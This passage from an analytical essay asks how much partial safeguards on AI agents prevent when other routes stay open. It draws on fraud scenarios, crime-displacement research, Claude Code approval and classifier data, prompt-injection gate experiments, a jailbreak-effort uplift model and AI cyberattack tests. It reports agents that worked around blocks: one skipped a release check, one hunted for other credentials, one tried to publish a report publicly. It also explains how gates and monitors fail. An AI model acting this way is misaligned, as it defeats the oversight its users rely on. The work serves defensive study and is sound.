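Another critic considers a DNA synthesiser sold with a proof that it can't make dangerous sequences. Even a buyer who can check every line of the proof still has to establish that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, because it could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The critic concludes that such a proof would need intensive and continuing physical inspection.

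These are good objections to calling a gate "guaranteed" on the strength of its proof alone, but weaker objections to building one. The inspection would be necessary even without the proof, and the proof gives inspectors one less thing to worry about. The objections also strengthen the case for spending on blocking the easiest way around the gate, since a back door in the machine may be much easier to exploit than an error in the checker.

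### Fraudsters who don't compare routes

The easiest-route calculation applies only to someone who knows all the routes and compares them. An agent that misreads a decimal point isn't choosing between routes, so the gate stops its mistake even if the website offers a way around it.

Deliberate fraudsters also differ in what they know. Suppose one has bought software for forging invoices but knows nothing about the firm's staff. The payment tool is this person's only route. A very good check raises the work from 30 days to 60, and a proven one stops the fraud, even though the website is open. The proof is worth having against this fraudster even before the firm closes the website.

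An employee who already has the bank password is the opposite case. Nobody needs to persuade this employee, so the website route might take an afternoon. The cap adds nothing, because the tool was never this person's easiest way to steal the money.

Capable AI agents will probably come to resemble the well-informed fraudster. An agent can try many routes quickly, and one that is only trying to finish its task may respond to a refusal by trying another tool. Moon and Varshney are right that better models don't weaken their theorem, but better models may find ungated routes faster, which could shorten the 40-day detour to four days.

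Another reply to the strict view is that the firm can close bypasses one at a time, starting with the cheapest. Gating the tool raises C from 30 to 40, and closing the website raises it to 90. The firm can then work on protecting the key. The gate is a necessary first step, because a well-informed fraudster will use the tool while it is unprotected, whatever the firm does about the other routes.

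Anderson's panel would have doubted this. It thought that patching known faults in existing operating systems was a futile way to make them secure enough for the Air Force, because nobody could tell when the last serious flaw had been fixed. That seems right for a program with hundreds of thousands of instructions and no clear list of ways to get into it.

Payments are easier, because all three of the fraudster's routes end at the firm's bank account. If the bank itself limited the account to 5,000 euros a day, the same limit would apply to the forged invoices, the persuaded employee and the stolen key. To take more, the fraudster would have to get somebody to raise it. Wu and colleagues define the execution boundary as the last point within a system's scope where it can refuse an action before the action has an outside effect. A gate closer to the effect has fewer routes around it.

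The bank's limit would probably not be formally proven. But if it takes more than 40 days to defeat, it protects better against a well-informed fraudster than a proven cap on the tool alone. The strict view therefore supports moving a gate more than it supports removing one.

Some harms have no single place where a gate could catch them. A confidential file can leave a firm by email, through an upload or in a photograph of a screen. Closing these routes one by one may make a leak harder, but the firm can't expect to close them all.

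The strict view is right about what people may claim. To claim that a gate prevents an outcome, they need to show that every route to the outcome passes through it, and no proof about the gate's own decisions can show that. The firm can accurately tell its auditors that no more than 5,000 euros a day can leave through the tool, but not that the firm will never lose more than 5,000 euros a day. The view is also right that a better check on one route won't stop a well-informed attacker who has an easier one. But it is wrong to treat a gate that doesn't prevent the outcome as worthless. Ten extra days is still a small gain, and some people and agents will never look for a way around the gate.

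## The case that a bypassable gate can do harm

On the strict view, a payment cap with a known workaround is worth little against a well-informed fraudster. A more pessimistic view is that the firm may lose more money with the cap than without it. That could happen if the firm trusts the cap too much and relaxes its other precautions, if blocked fraudsters switch to a more damaging method, or if the fraud moves from a tool that records everything to a channel nobody monitors.

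### Trusting the gate too much

Suppose the firm learns that its cap has a proof and tells the accountant to stop checking the books on Fridays. Nobody would then notice the daily payments, and forged invoices could take the whole million in about 40 weeks, even though the proof is still correct.

The firm may also give the agent more suppliers to pay and larger accounts to pay them from. A gate that halves the harm from each task leaves the firm worse off once the agent does more than twice as many tasks.

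Loose language makes both mistakes easier. People call anything from a proven cap to a fallible AI judge a "guardrail", and by early 2025 the word was so common in discussions of AI risk that the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy wrote a white paper about the trend. A buyer can learn little from the label about what a product will catch. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available classifier that flags harmful content. It caught 85% of the violations in a hand-picked set but only 54% of the malicious instructions from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents, so a firm that relied on the first figure would greatly overestimate its protection against such instructions.

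The best evidence of misplaced trust comes from gates that rely on a person's approval. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, has a manual mode in which users must approve commands before they run. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

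Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading. If 3% of requests deserved a refusal, perfectly careful users would approve 97%. To find out whether people were still reading, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them that it was studying their approvals. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

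Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An operator who believes that human approval stops 90% of dangerous commands expects 10 in every 100 to get through, but at the testers' rate 86 would.

The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for its alternative, auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the commands. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before anyone should rely on that level of protection.

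Frequent approval requests also lead users to bypass the gate themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

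There is less evidence that people give an agent more scope because a gate exists. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who opens three or four Claude Code sessions at once under auto mode and checks on them when necessary. He still reviews each action when the work affects other teams. This is a supplier's account of a satisfied customer, and it shows more delegation but not more harm.

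The added scope does depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17% of them. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Defenders of gates can reply that removing the gate won't bring back careful supervision, because many users had already stopped supervising. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those under auto mode. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI model graded the sessions and people who choose different modes may do different work. But it suggests that a fallible gate can do better than the supervision it actually replaces. Anthropic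 concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request.

### When blocked harm moves elsewhere

Displacement is the move of a blocked harm to another route, target or method. It usually reduces a gate's benefit without making the gate harmful. Suppose a share s of the blocked acts reappear elsewhere, and each does d times as much damage as it would have done on the original route. If the gate blocks everything on that route, it does more harm than good when

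s × d > 1.

If three in ten fraudsters switch, each of them would have to steal more than 3.3 times as much as before for the gate to backfire. Whether it backfires therefore depends on how many fraudsters switch and what they switch to.

Criminologists have studied for decades whether locks and cameras merely move crime elsewhere, because critics often say they do. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the circumstances of a crime rather than the offender's character. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 looked for displacement or its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where nobody intervened. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, these 102 contained more than 570 separate checks, and two reviewers independently recorded whether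 each was consistent with either effect.

Signs of displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and signs of diffusion of benefits in 27%. The closest equivalent to finding a way round a gate is a change of tactics, which appeared in 11 of 49 checks, or 22%. In 13 studies that allowed the crime prevented to be compared with the crime that moved nearby, the measures were still beneficial on average. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

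These percentages are shares of checks, not shares of crimes that moved, so they can't supply a value for s. They may also be too low, because offenders can move to places that keep no data or to offences that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with other places and methods, and whether other opportunities are close by. Career criminals and people funding an addiction tend to look for another target or method, while opportunists often give up. Those who switch prefer targets and tactics like the ones they already know. That is mildly encouraging for the payment cap, since some invoice forgers won't know how to persuade an employee.

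Airport security is a worse precedent, because metal detectors reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but also increased assassinations. These results come from *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which used quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Enders and Sandler modelled each type of attack using the recent history of all the types, and tested whether the numbers shifted after governments adopted new policies.

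Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as businesses do. When one type of attack starts to require more resources, they switch to similar types.

A review that pooled five studies found that airport screening led to about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention practices. The change in the total was not statistically significant. These figures imply that s is about 1.1, so screening would have backfired if the other attacks were as harmful as hijackings. Sandler has concluded that they may have been more harmful. According to the US National Science Foundation, terrorists who switched from attacking facilities to attacking people may have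 caused fewer recorded incidents but more harm to people.

That estimate of s is rough. Four of the five studies drew on the same two decades, so they aren't independent, and political events may also have contributed to the rise in other attacks. Screening did clearly deter hijackings. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that new hijacking attempts became less likely when checkpoints made capture more certain.

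The strongest evidence that people may not switch to another method when one is blocked comes from suicide prevention. Suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from Britain's household gas in the 1960s and 1970s. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they continued to rise in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

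These figures give a rough estimate of s. Gas accounted for 40% of the 5,714 deaths in 1963, or about 2,290, which leaves about 3,430 by all other methods. If none of the 3,693 deaths in 1975 were from gas, deaths by other methods had risen by about 260. Even if all of these people would otherwise have used gas, the shift to other methods would be only about 12% of the earlier gas deaths.

This estimate assumes that the other deaths would have stayed level if the gas hadn't changed. *The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide declined, which supports the link with gas but doesn't test that assumption. In Scotland and the Netherlands, the change in the gas supply seemed to have less effect on total suicides because suicides by other methods increased. *Crime as Opportunity* (Clarke and Mayhew) concluded that this increase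 coincided with the change but wasn't caused by it. If that is wrong, more people switched methods there than in England and Wales.

Clarke and Mayhew think a suicide requires both a period of weakened restraint and a method that the person finds neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Many people didn't look for a substitute when the familiar method was gone. Clarke and Mayhew see this as the clearest demonstration that blocking an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts.

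Most of what stopped these people may not stop an AI agent with a goal. A crisis can pass before somebody finds another method, but an agent's goal typically lasts as long as its task. A burglar who knows one neighbourhood is reluctant to work in another, whereas a general-purpose agent has some knowledge of most common tools. It can also try again in seconds and has no prison sentence to fear. The terrorist groups are the closest of the three precedents because they had a lasting aim and several ways to pursue it.

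Anthropic describes incidents that fit this pattern. When a check before a software release failed, an agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Another agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other credentials. A third agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The upload had failed because of an ordinary fault, not because a gate blocked it, but the agent still responded by choosing a much worse route.

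However, these agents weren't trying to do harm. The agent with the report only needed to get it to somebody, and many ways of doing that were harmless. Most of an ordinary agent's alternatives are probably harmless, unlike a hijacker's, which nearly all do harm. So a large share of agents may switch while each switch does little harm. Anthropic says that Claude usually finds a safer way after a block or asks the user, but doesn't say how often Claude finds a worse one. An agent that a fraudster has taken over is more like the hijacker.

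### When harm moves out of sight

A gate can also do harm by pushing someone onto a route that does the same damage each week but takes longer to discover. Suppose a different gate on the payment tool allows payments only to approved suppliers. Before the firm installed it, a dishonest employee could get the agent to pay a friend's company 1,000 euros a week. The tool's log records every payee, so the accountant would find the fraud after four weeks, when the firm had lost 4,000 euros. With the gate in place, the employee makes the same payments on the bank's website. These don't appear in the tool's log, so the accountant finds the fraud only after a year, when the firm has lost 52,000 euros.

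Suppose there are 100 such employees at many similar firms. Without the gate, they take 400,000 euros in total. With it, 90 give up and ten move to the website, where they take 520,000 euros in total. The gate has stopped nine frauds in ten but increased losses by 30%. In the formula, s is 0.1 and d is 13.

Ray proves that a firm can't always predict such effects by recording what its agent does without a gate and counting the harmful actions the gate would have blocked. This holds even when every action is visible, because blocking one action can change what the agent proposes next.

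The proof uses two imaginary agents, A and B, which each propose two actions. For both agents, the first action is harmful with probability q, and if the gate allows it, the second is always harmless. So without a gate, the two agents produce the same pattern of records. If the gate blocks the first action, A's second action is harmless, while B's is harmful with probability p.

The judge in this example gives every action the same score, so the gate can't separate harmful actions from harmless ones. To rule out harm from A, it must always block the first action, which is harmless with probability 1 − q. To rule out harm from B, it must block both actions, which blocks an average of (1 − q) + (1 − p) harmless actions per run. If q is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the gate blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per run for A and 1.4 for B. The firm can't learn which average will apply from ungated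 runs, however many it records.

The same example shows how a gate can increase harm. In the ungated records of B, the second action is always harmless, so a firm might decide to check only the first. But a gate that blocks the first action and ignores the second raises the share of B's runs that end in harm from 10% to 50%.

Ray also tested whether real agents behave like B by rerunning part of the experiment in which a gate had cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. The attacks were malicious instructions planted in material the agent read during its tasks. Ray ran 389 combinations of a task and an attack, covering banking, travel and workplace messaging, each with and without the gate.

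Without the gate, 38 attacks succeeded, and with it, 9 did. Of the attacks that succeeded in only one condition, 34 did so without the gate and 5 with it. A more lenient gate did much worse. With that gate, 22 attacks succeeded that had failed without it, while 29 succeeded only without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.40).

Ray argues that some attacks succeeded only with a gate because blocks sent the agent down a different path, and regards them as proof that gates change what agents propose. The evidence does not prove this, because some of these attacks may have succeeded by chance. In an earlier run of the same 389 combinations without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded instead of 38, so at least seven outcomes changed even though the agent, tasks and attacks were the same. Comparing two ungated runs case by case would show how many outcomes to expect to change without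 a gate.

Another of Ray's tests shows that a judge's scores on a fixed list can be a poor predictor of its value in use. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 written instructions, and none was significantly better than Gemma 2 9B. But as a live gate, Gemma didn't significantly reduce attacks at any of the three settings Ray tried. On banking tasks, the setting that blocked most stopped 35% of the agent's calls and reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task success fell from 41% to 33%. Feedback from blocking could explain this, but so could the difference between judging a written instruction and judging a tool call.

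In these experiments, all the agent's tool calls went through the gate, so the agent could switch only between gated actions. The stricter gate still reduced attacks by about three quarters. An agent with an ungated route would have had more ways to switch, some of which might have left no record for Ray to count.

### What a designer can remove

False assurance is the easiest of these problems to reduce, because it arises from the firm's own decisions. The firm can keep the Friday check and describe the cap as a limit on one tool. It can plant fake dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did, to measure how often its approvers refuse. It can also ask approvers to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, but they suggest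 that people read the plans.

The firm can also keep fraud from moving out of sight if all payment routes go through the same bank. A daily comparison of the bank's list with the tool's log would catch each website fraud after the first payment. The ten employees who switched would then take 10,000 euros in total, and the supplier gate would reduce losses by 97.5% instead of increasing them by 30%. It makes sense to start this comparison before installing the gate, so that the first employees to switch don't go undetected for a year.

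Any partial barrier leads to displacement. Whether people use a route that is still open depends mostly on their motives and skills, which the designer doesn't control. The designer has more influence over an AI agent. When Claude Code's auto mode refuses an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. These limits catch an agent that keeps trying gated actions, but not one that succeeds on its first attempt by an ungated route.

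A gate can also make better decisions if it uses a record of what it has already blocked. Ray calculated the best possible gates for a simplified agent that may try again after a block. With the risk of harm held at 5%, a gate that used the full history of the run had a blocking cost of 0.55, against 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold. Closing the other routes works better still, because anything the agent tries after a block then has to pass the check too.

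The firm has neither option when someone can also leak a confidential file by photographing a screen. It then has to judge whether stopping some leaks with a gate on outgoing email is worth losing the email records that would have helped it trace the others.

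## How much cost the detour adds

A gate that leaves some routes open can still prevent harm if those routes cost enough to deter people, or if somebody notices in time that a fraudster is using them. Much of the disagreement about these gates is over whether real detours are costly and whether they will stay costly once AI systems do the work.

The payment cap raises a well-informed fraudster's work from 30 days to 40, because the shortest remaining route takes 40 days. Whether the extra ten days matter depends on how long fraudsters are prepared to work.

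### From days of work to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) present an *uplift model*, which converts the effort of getting round safeguards into expected harm. Their example is a company that sells access to an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, uses classifiers to block other such requests and bans people who keep trying. Some people will still find a *jailbreak*, an input that gets round these safeguards. Clymer and colleagues ask whether finding one takes enough effort to put people off, and a firm can ask the same about bypassing its gate.

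The company first measures how long it takes to get past its safeguards. It pays a *red team*, people who attack the safeguards on its behalf, to work through a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of the route to harm. It grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards) and records how many requests each red-teamer has fulfilled after a given time. Bans would keep interrupting the test, so the company leaves the red-teamers' accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the company's identity checks. The result is E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests, which varies from person to person.

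Experts then estimate two curves. One is p(t), the chance that somebody who spends t days on an attempt succeeds. The other is f(t), which describes how many days people will invest. If a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a success, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Suppose half of them spend 20 days, which gives a 2% chance, and half spend 60 days, which gives 10%. The average is 6%, so 50 attempts a year would produce three successes on average.

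The *uplift* is the risk with the safeguarded assistant available minus the risk with no assistant. Both calculations use the same a, D and f(t) and differ only in the success curve. Equation 2, which gives the risk with no assistant, mistakenly uses the success curve for an assistant without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues must have meant the curve for no assistant, which they define but use in none of the equations. As printed, the equation would make the uplift of any safeguarded assistant zero or negative, since safeguards can only slow people down.

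To get the success curve with safeguards, p₂, Clymer and colleagues shift the curve without them, p₁:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

Q is the number of requests a person makes per day, so r requests take r/Q days without safeguards. If Q is 3, 90 requests take 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests adds ten days in total, a person has the same chance of success after 40 days as they would have had after 30 without safeguards. The safeguards make the attempt longer, so some people give up, but those who finish are no less likely to succeed.

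The calculation rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false, but that a company can choose its figures so that the errors overstate the risk:

- Nobody causes large-scale harm by this route with less than two weeks' work.
- A fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
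- People make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and just take longer.
- People aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

These people are novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is still more useful than no model. They say the method suits harms that need days or weeks of work with the assistant, and they leave much faster harms as an open question. The method is therefore a better fit for a human fraudster who spends weeks preparing than for an AI agent that might prepare in hours.

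The effort needed to find a bypass also stops protecting anybody once the person who found it shares it. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when a jailbreak that works on nearly any request becomes public. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the company's limit, so a company that reacts within one month stays below it. Their hypothetical company also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. In the payment example, the first fraudster may need 40 days to work out how to persuade the firm's staff, but somebody who buys that fraudster's script might need three.

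### The payment cap in the model

The calculation becomes much simpler if nobody can succeed before finishing the work and everybody who finishes has the same chance p of getting the money, whichever route they took. The integral is then p multiplied by the share of fraudsters who are willing to work for at least as long as the cheapest route takes. If that route takes C days and S(C) is the share willing to invest that many,

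R = a × D × p × S(C).

Because the cap changes only C, the percentage by which it cuts completed attempts doesn't depend on the number of fraudsters, the size of the theft or the chance of success.

Suppose that willingness to invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so that S(t) = e^(−t/30). Each fraudster is then equally likely to give up on any day, however long they have already worked. Without the cap, 37 fraudsters in every 100 would last the 30 days that forging invoices takes. With it, 26 would last the 40 days that the website route takes, which is 28% fewer. If the bank also refuses website payments, only the 90-day theft of the key is left, and 5 would last that long, which is 86% fewer than without the cap.

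Fraudsters' persistence may instead follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few people carry on far longer than the rest. If the share willing to spend t days is 10/t, everyone will spend at least ten days, one in ten will spend 100 and one in 100 will spend 1,000. The cap then cuts completed attempts by 25%, and closing the website as well cuts them by 67%. That leaves 11 fraudsters in 100 who would steal the key, more than twice as many as under the exponential distribution. They may also be the best organised and steal the most, but the formula uses the same damage for every theft.

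The two distributions give similar answers for the cap, but both depend on invented figures for patience. The cap would cut completed attempts by 63% if the exponential mean were ten days, and by 10% if it were 100 days. Nobody seems to have measured how long payment fraudsters persist. Clymer and colleagues would get their distribution by surveying experts on the threat, which is reasonable, but the answer would still depend on the experts' judgement.

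A detour that is hard for some people and easy for others also deters less than its average length suggests. Suppose half the fraudsters have a friend at the firm, so the website takes them 30 days, while the other half need 50. The average is still 40 days, but under the exponential distribution the cap cuts completed attempts by 24% instead of 28%. The cap has no effect on the half with a friend, and the longer delay stops more of the others, but not enough to compensate.

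### When an AI does the work

Now suppose that an AI makes every route ten times faster, so that forging the invoices takes three days, using the website takes four and stealing the key takes nine. The fraudsters are as patient as before. The table gives the number in every 100 who would finish, with the cut compared with no gate:

| Patience and speed of work | No gate | Cap, website open | Cap, website closed |
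|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, human speed | 36.8 | 26.4 (28% fewer) | 5.0 (86% fewer) |
| Long-tailed, human speed | 33.3 | 25.0 (25% fewer) | 11.1 (67% fewer) |
| Exponential, ten times faster | 90.5 | 87.5 (3% fewer) | 74.1 (18% fewer) |
| Long-tailed, ten times faster | 100 | 100 (no change) | 100 (no change) |

Under the exponential distribution, the cut in attempts depends on how many days the gate adds, and the cap now adds one day instead of ten. Under the long-tailed distribution, it depends on how long the new route takes relative to the old one. That ratio doesn't change when every route speeds up equally, so the cap would still cut attempts by 25% if the AI made the work three times faster. At ten times faster, every route takes less than the ten days everybody in this example is willing to spend, so nobody gives up.

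These figures assume that each fraudster makes only one attempt, but someone who needs three days instead of 30 has time to try other firms. Suppose that every firm has the same defences and that fraudsters keep going until their patience runs out. If their patience is exponentially distributed, the chance of completing at least k attempts is e^(−kC/30), and summing over k ≥ 1 gives an average of 1/(e^(C/30) − 1) completed attempts per fraudster. With the faster AI, the average is 9.5 without the cap, 7.0 with it and 2.9 with the website closed as well.

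The cap therefore cuts completed attempts by 26%, and the two measures together cut them by 70%. These cuts are much larger than 3% and 18%, because friction still limits how many frauds a person can fit into their time. But the cap's 26% comes off a much larger total than at human speed, where the average fraudster would have completed only 0.58 attempts with no cap.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up payment fraud, and the best evidence on detours comes from attacks on computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates how long a cybersecurity task a model can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, counting only tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding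 past earlier projections* (2026). Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since beaten the 4.7-month trend.

AIs that can do longer tasks can work unattended for longer, even if they don't work faster, so a fraudster may spend an hour setting up a job that used to take a month. The number of days a person is willing to spend then becomes a poor measure of what deters them. Money and the risk of arrest probably matter more, and the uplift model would have to count them separately.

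### Friction and hard barriers

*Friction* is protection that makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. It has kept many computer systems safe. For about 20 years, a motivated and well-funded group could probably have broken into most of them, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Breaking in often wasn't worth the trouble, because skilled people are expensive and several layers of protection made the work slow.

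Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, suggest that this is changing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model took hours to write attacks that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. They warn that protections relying mainly on friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", because models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They think hard barriers are still important.

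The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's layered defences.

The model did succeed when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. A single flaw usually allowed only one forbidden action, which wasn't enough to be useful, but in nearly a dozen cases the model combined two to four flaws into a working attack. One defence that Carlini and colleagues class as a hard barrier hides information that the attacker needs. It failed when the model found a second flaw that revealed the information.

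In the formula for the payment example, friction raises C, the number of days an attempt takes, while a hard barrier lowers p, the chance that somebody who does the work succeeds. Suppose only one attacker in five can find the further flaw needed to get past a barrier. The barrier then prevents 80% of the successes, whether the search takes a month or an afternoon. Faster work therefore doesn't weaken a barrier the way it weakens friction. But a better model may find flaws that others miss, which would raise the share of attackers who succeed.

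How far it rises depends partly on how many flaws are left. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily audited software in the world, and raised four false alarms. This is encouraging for small, carefully checked gates, since a proof is even more thorough than an audit.

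A barrier also has to cover the route the attacker takes. Mythos Preview took complete control of machines running another operating system, FreeBSD, from across the network through a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Several protections would normally have stood in the way, but none covered that part of the code. Carlini and colleagues say that from reading the code alone they might have expected one of these protections to hold, but trying the attack showed otherwise. A firm could likewise test its detours instead of estimating their length.

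Anthropic sells the model, and outsiders couldn't check most of the claims because maintainers of the affected software had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Carlini and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore compiled the public evidence two months later. From about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because spending on the search had also risen sharply. A newer version, Mythos 5, is modestly better.

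Tests of attacks on software also have limits. In one, Mythos Preview succeeded 72% of the time against the Firefox browser, compared with less than 1% for its predecessor. But Understanding AI points out that the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, and that most successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had already fixed. The result is evidence that AI has made one layer much easier to defeat, but it doesn't show that AI can defeat them all.

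In the payment example, the cap is a hard barrier on the tool, and only friction protects the website. The 28% cut came entirely from that friction, the ten extra days it takes to persuade an employee. A firm that expects fraudsters to use capable AI should therefore rely less on the cap to deter them and more on getting the bank to refuse website payments.

Defenders can also make detours longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the expert time needed to defeat a leading model's safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

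This is about a 40-fold increase, but seven hours is still roughly one working day. One extra day would cut completed attempts by about 3% under the exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. That understates the deterrent, because AISI expects novices to need far longer than its experts. But the improvement was uneven, and AISI found some systems still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI's experts later needed six hours to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests.

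An attacker can also choose which model to use. The research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably getting four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the models resisted, but each of the other two could be made to help for less than $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If either of those two is capable enough for the job, the attacker can get help for less than $300, however good the safeguards on the other models are.

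AISI still sees value in temporary obstacles to misuse. It expects the price of any given AI capability to keep falling, so that malicious users eventually get it cheaply. Strong safeguards on the best models delay that point and give defenders time to prepare, which some people call an *adaptation buffer*. Similarly, if the website route is a 40-day detour this year and a four-day detour next year, the firm has a year to close it, and the cap is worth more if the firm uses that time.

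### What an AI agent still lacks

The 3% figure assumed that AI speeds up every route equally, which is unlikely. Suppose forging invoices is all writing, so the AI cuts it from 30 days to three, and the AI doesn't help with stealing the key, which still takes 90 days. On the website route, the AI cuts the research and writing from ten days to one, but the fraudster must still wait 30 days for the employee to reply and start trusting them, so the route takes 31 days. The cap then raises the time for the fastest route from three days to 31. Under the exponential distribution, this cuts completed attempts by 61%, more than twice the effect at human speed.

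But if the AI can persuade employees in two days and still needs three to forge the invoices, the website is already the fastest route and the cap adds nothing. So a gate's value depends on whether the detour uses up something that an AI can't easily get more of.

The number of attempts is one of these things. An agent in a laboratory can fail a thousand times without consequence, but an employee who receives a strange request may report it. If each approach to an employee has a 10% chance of being reported, the agent has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of making 20 approaches without a report, and working ten times faster just makes the first report come sooner.

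Tests of AI models leave most of this out. AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks. These ranges don't yet include active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in 6 of 10 attempts, and in a real network the four failures might have ended the attack. AISI says its results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems. The results are probably a better guide to firms where nobody reads the alerts.

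Access is also hard to get. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, and the attacks on Linux worked only for somebody who already had an account. For an outsider, getting that initial access may be the hardest part. But the firm's own payment agent starts inside, where it reads the firm's email and works on its computers. If it can also reach a saved bank password, the website route may take it minutes. Keeping that password off any machine the agent uses costs the firm very little, and the agent then has to involve a person before it can use the website.

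Money is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs that searched OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a serious flaw and several dozen lesser problems. In another case, Mythos Preview took under a day and less than $2,000 to build a working attack from flaws that were already public. The larger sum would use up most of the budget of a novice in Clymer and colleagues' paper, but it is about 2% of what the fraudster hopes to steal. Cost still deters people with little to gain.

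An agent acting for itself would also have to obtain the money. According to AISI, the best models by mid-2025 were fairly good at simplified versions of tasks like obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto other computers and keep access to them. Those results are more than a year old, and AISI had seen rapid improvement on the same tests over the previous two years.

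Human cooperation is harder to judge. AISI found that conversations with AI models change people's political opinions, and that larger models change them more. Employees may not be much harder to persuade than voters, although sending away the firm's money is a bigger step than changing an opinion. A firm can make cooperation harder to get by requiring two employees to approve any payment on the website. If a fraudster has a one in five chance of persuading each of them, and the two decide independently, the chance of persuading both is one in 25. Colleagues often trust each other's judgement, so the real chance is probably higher.

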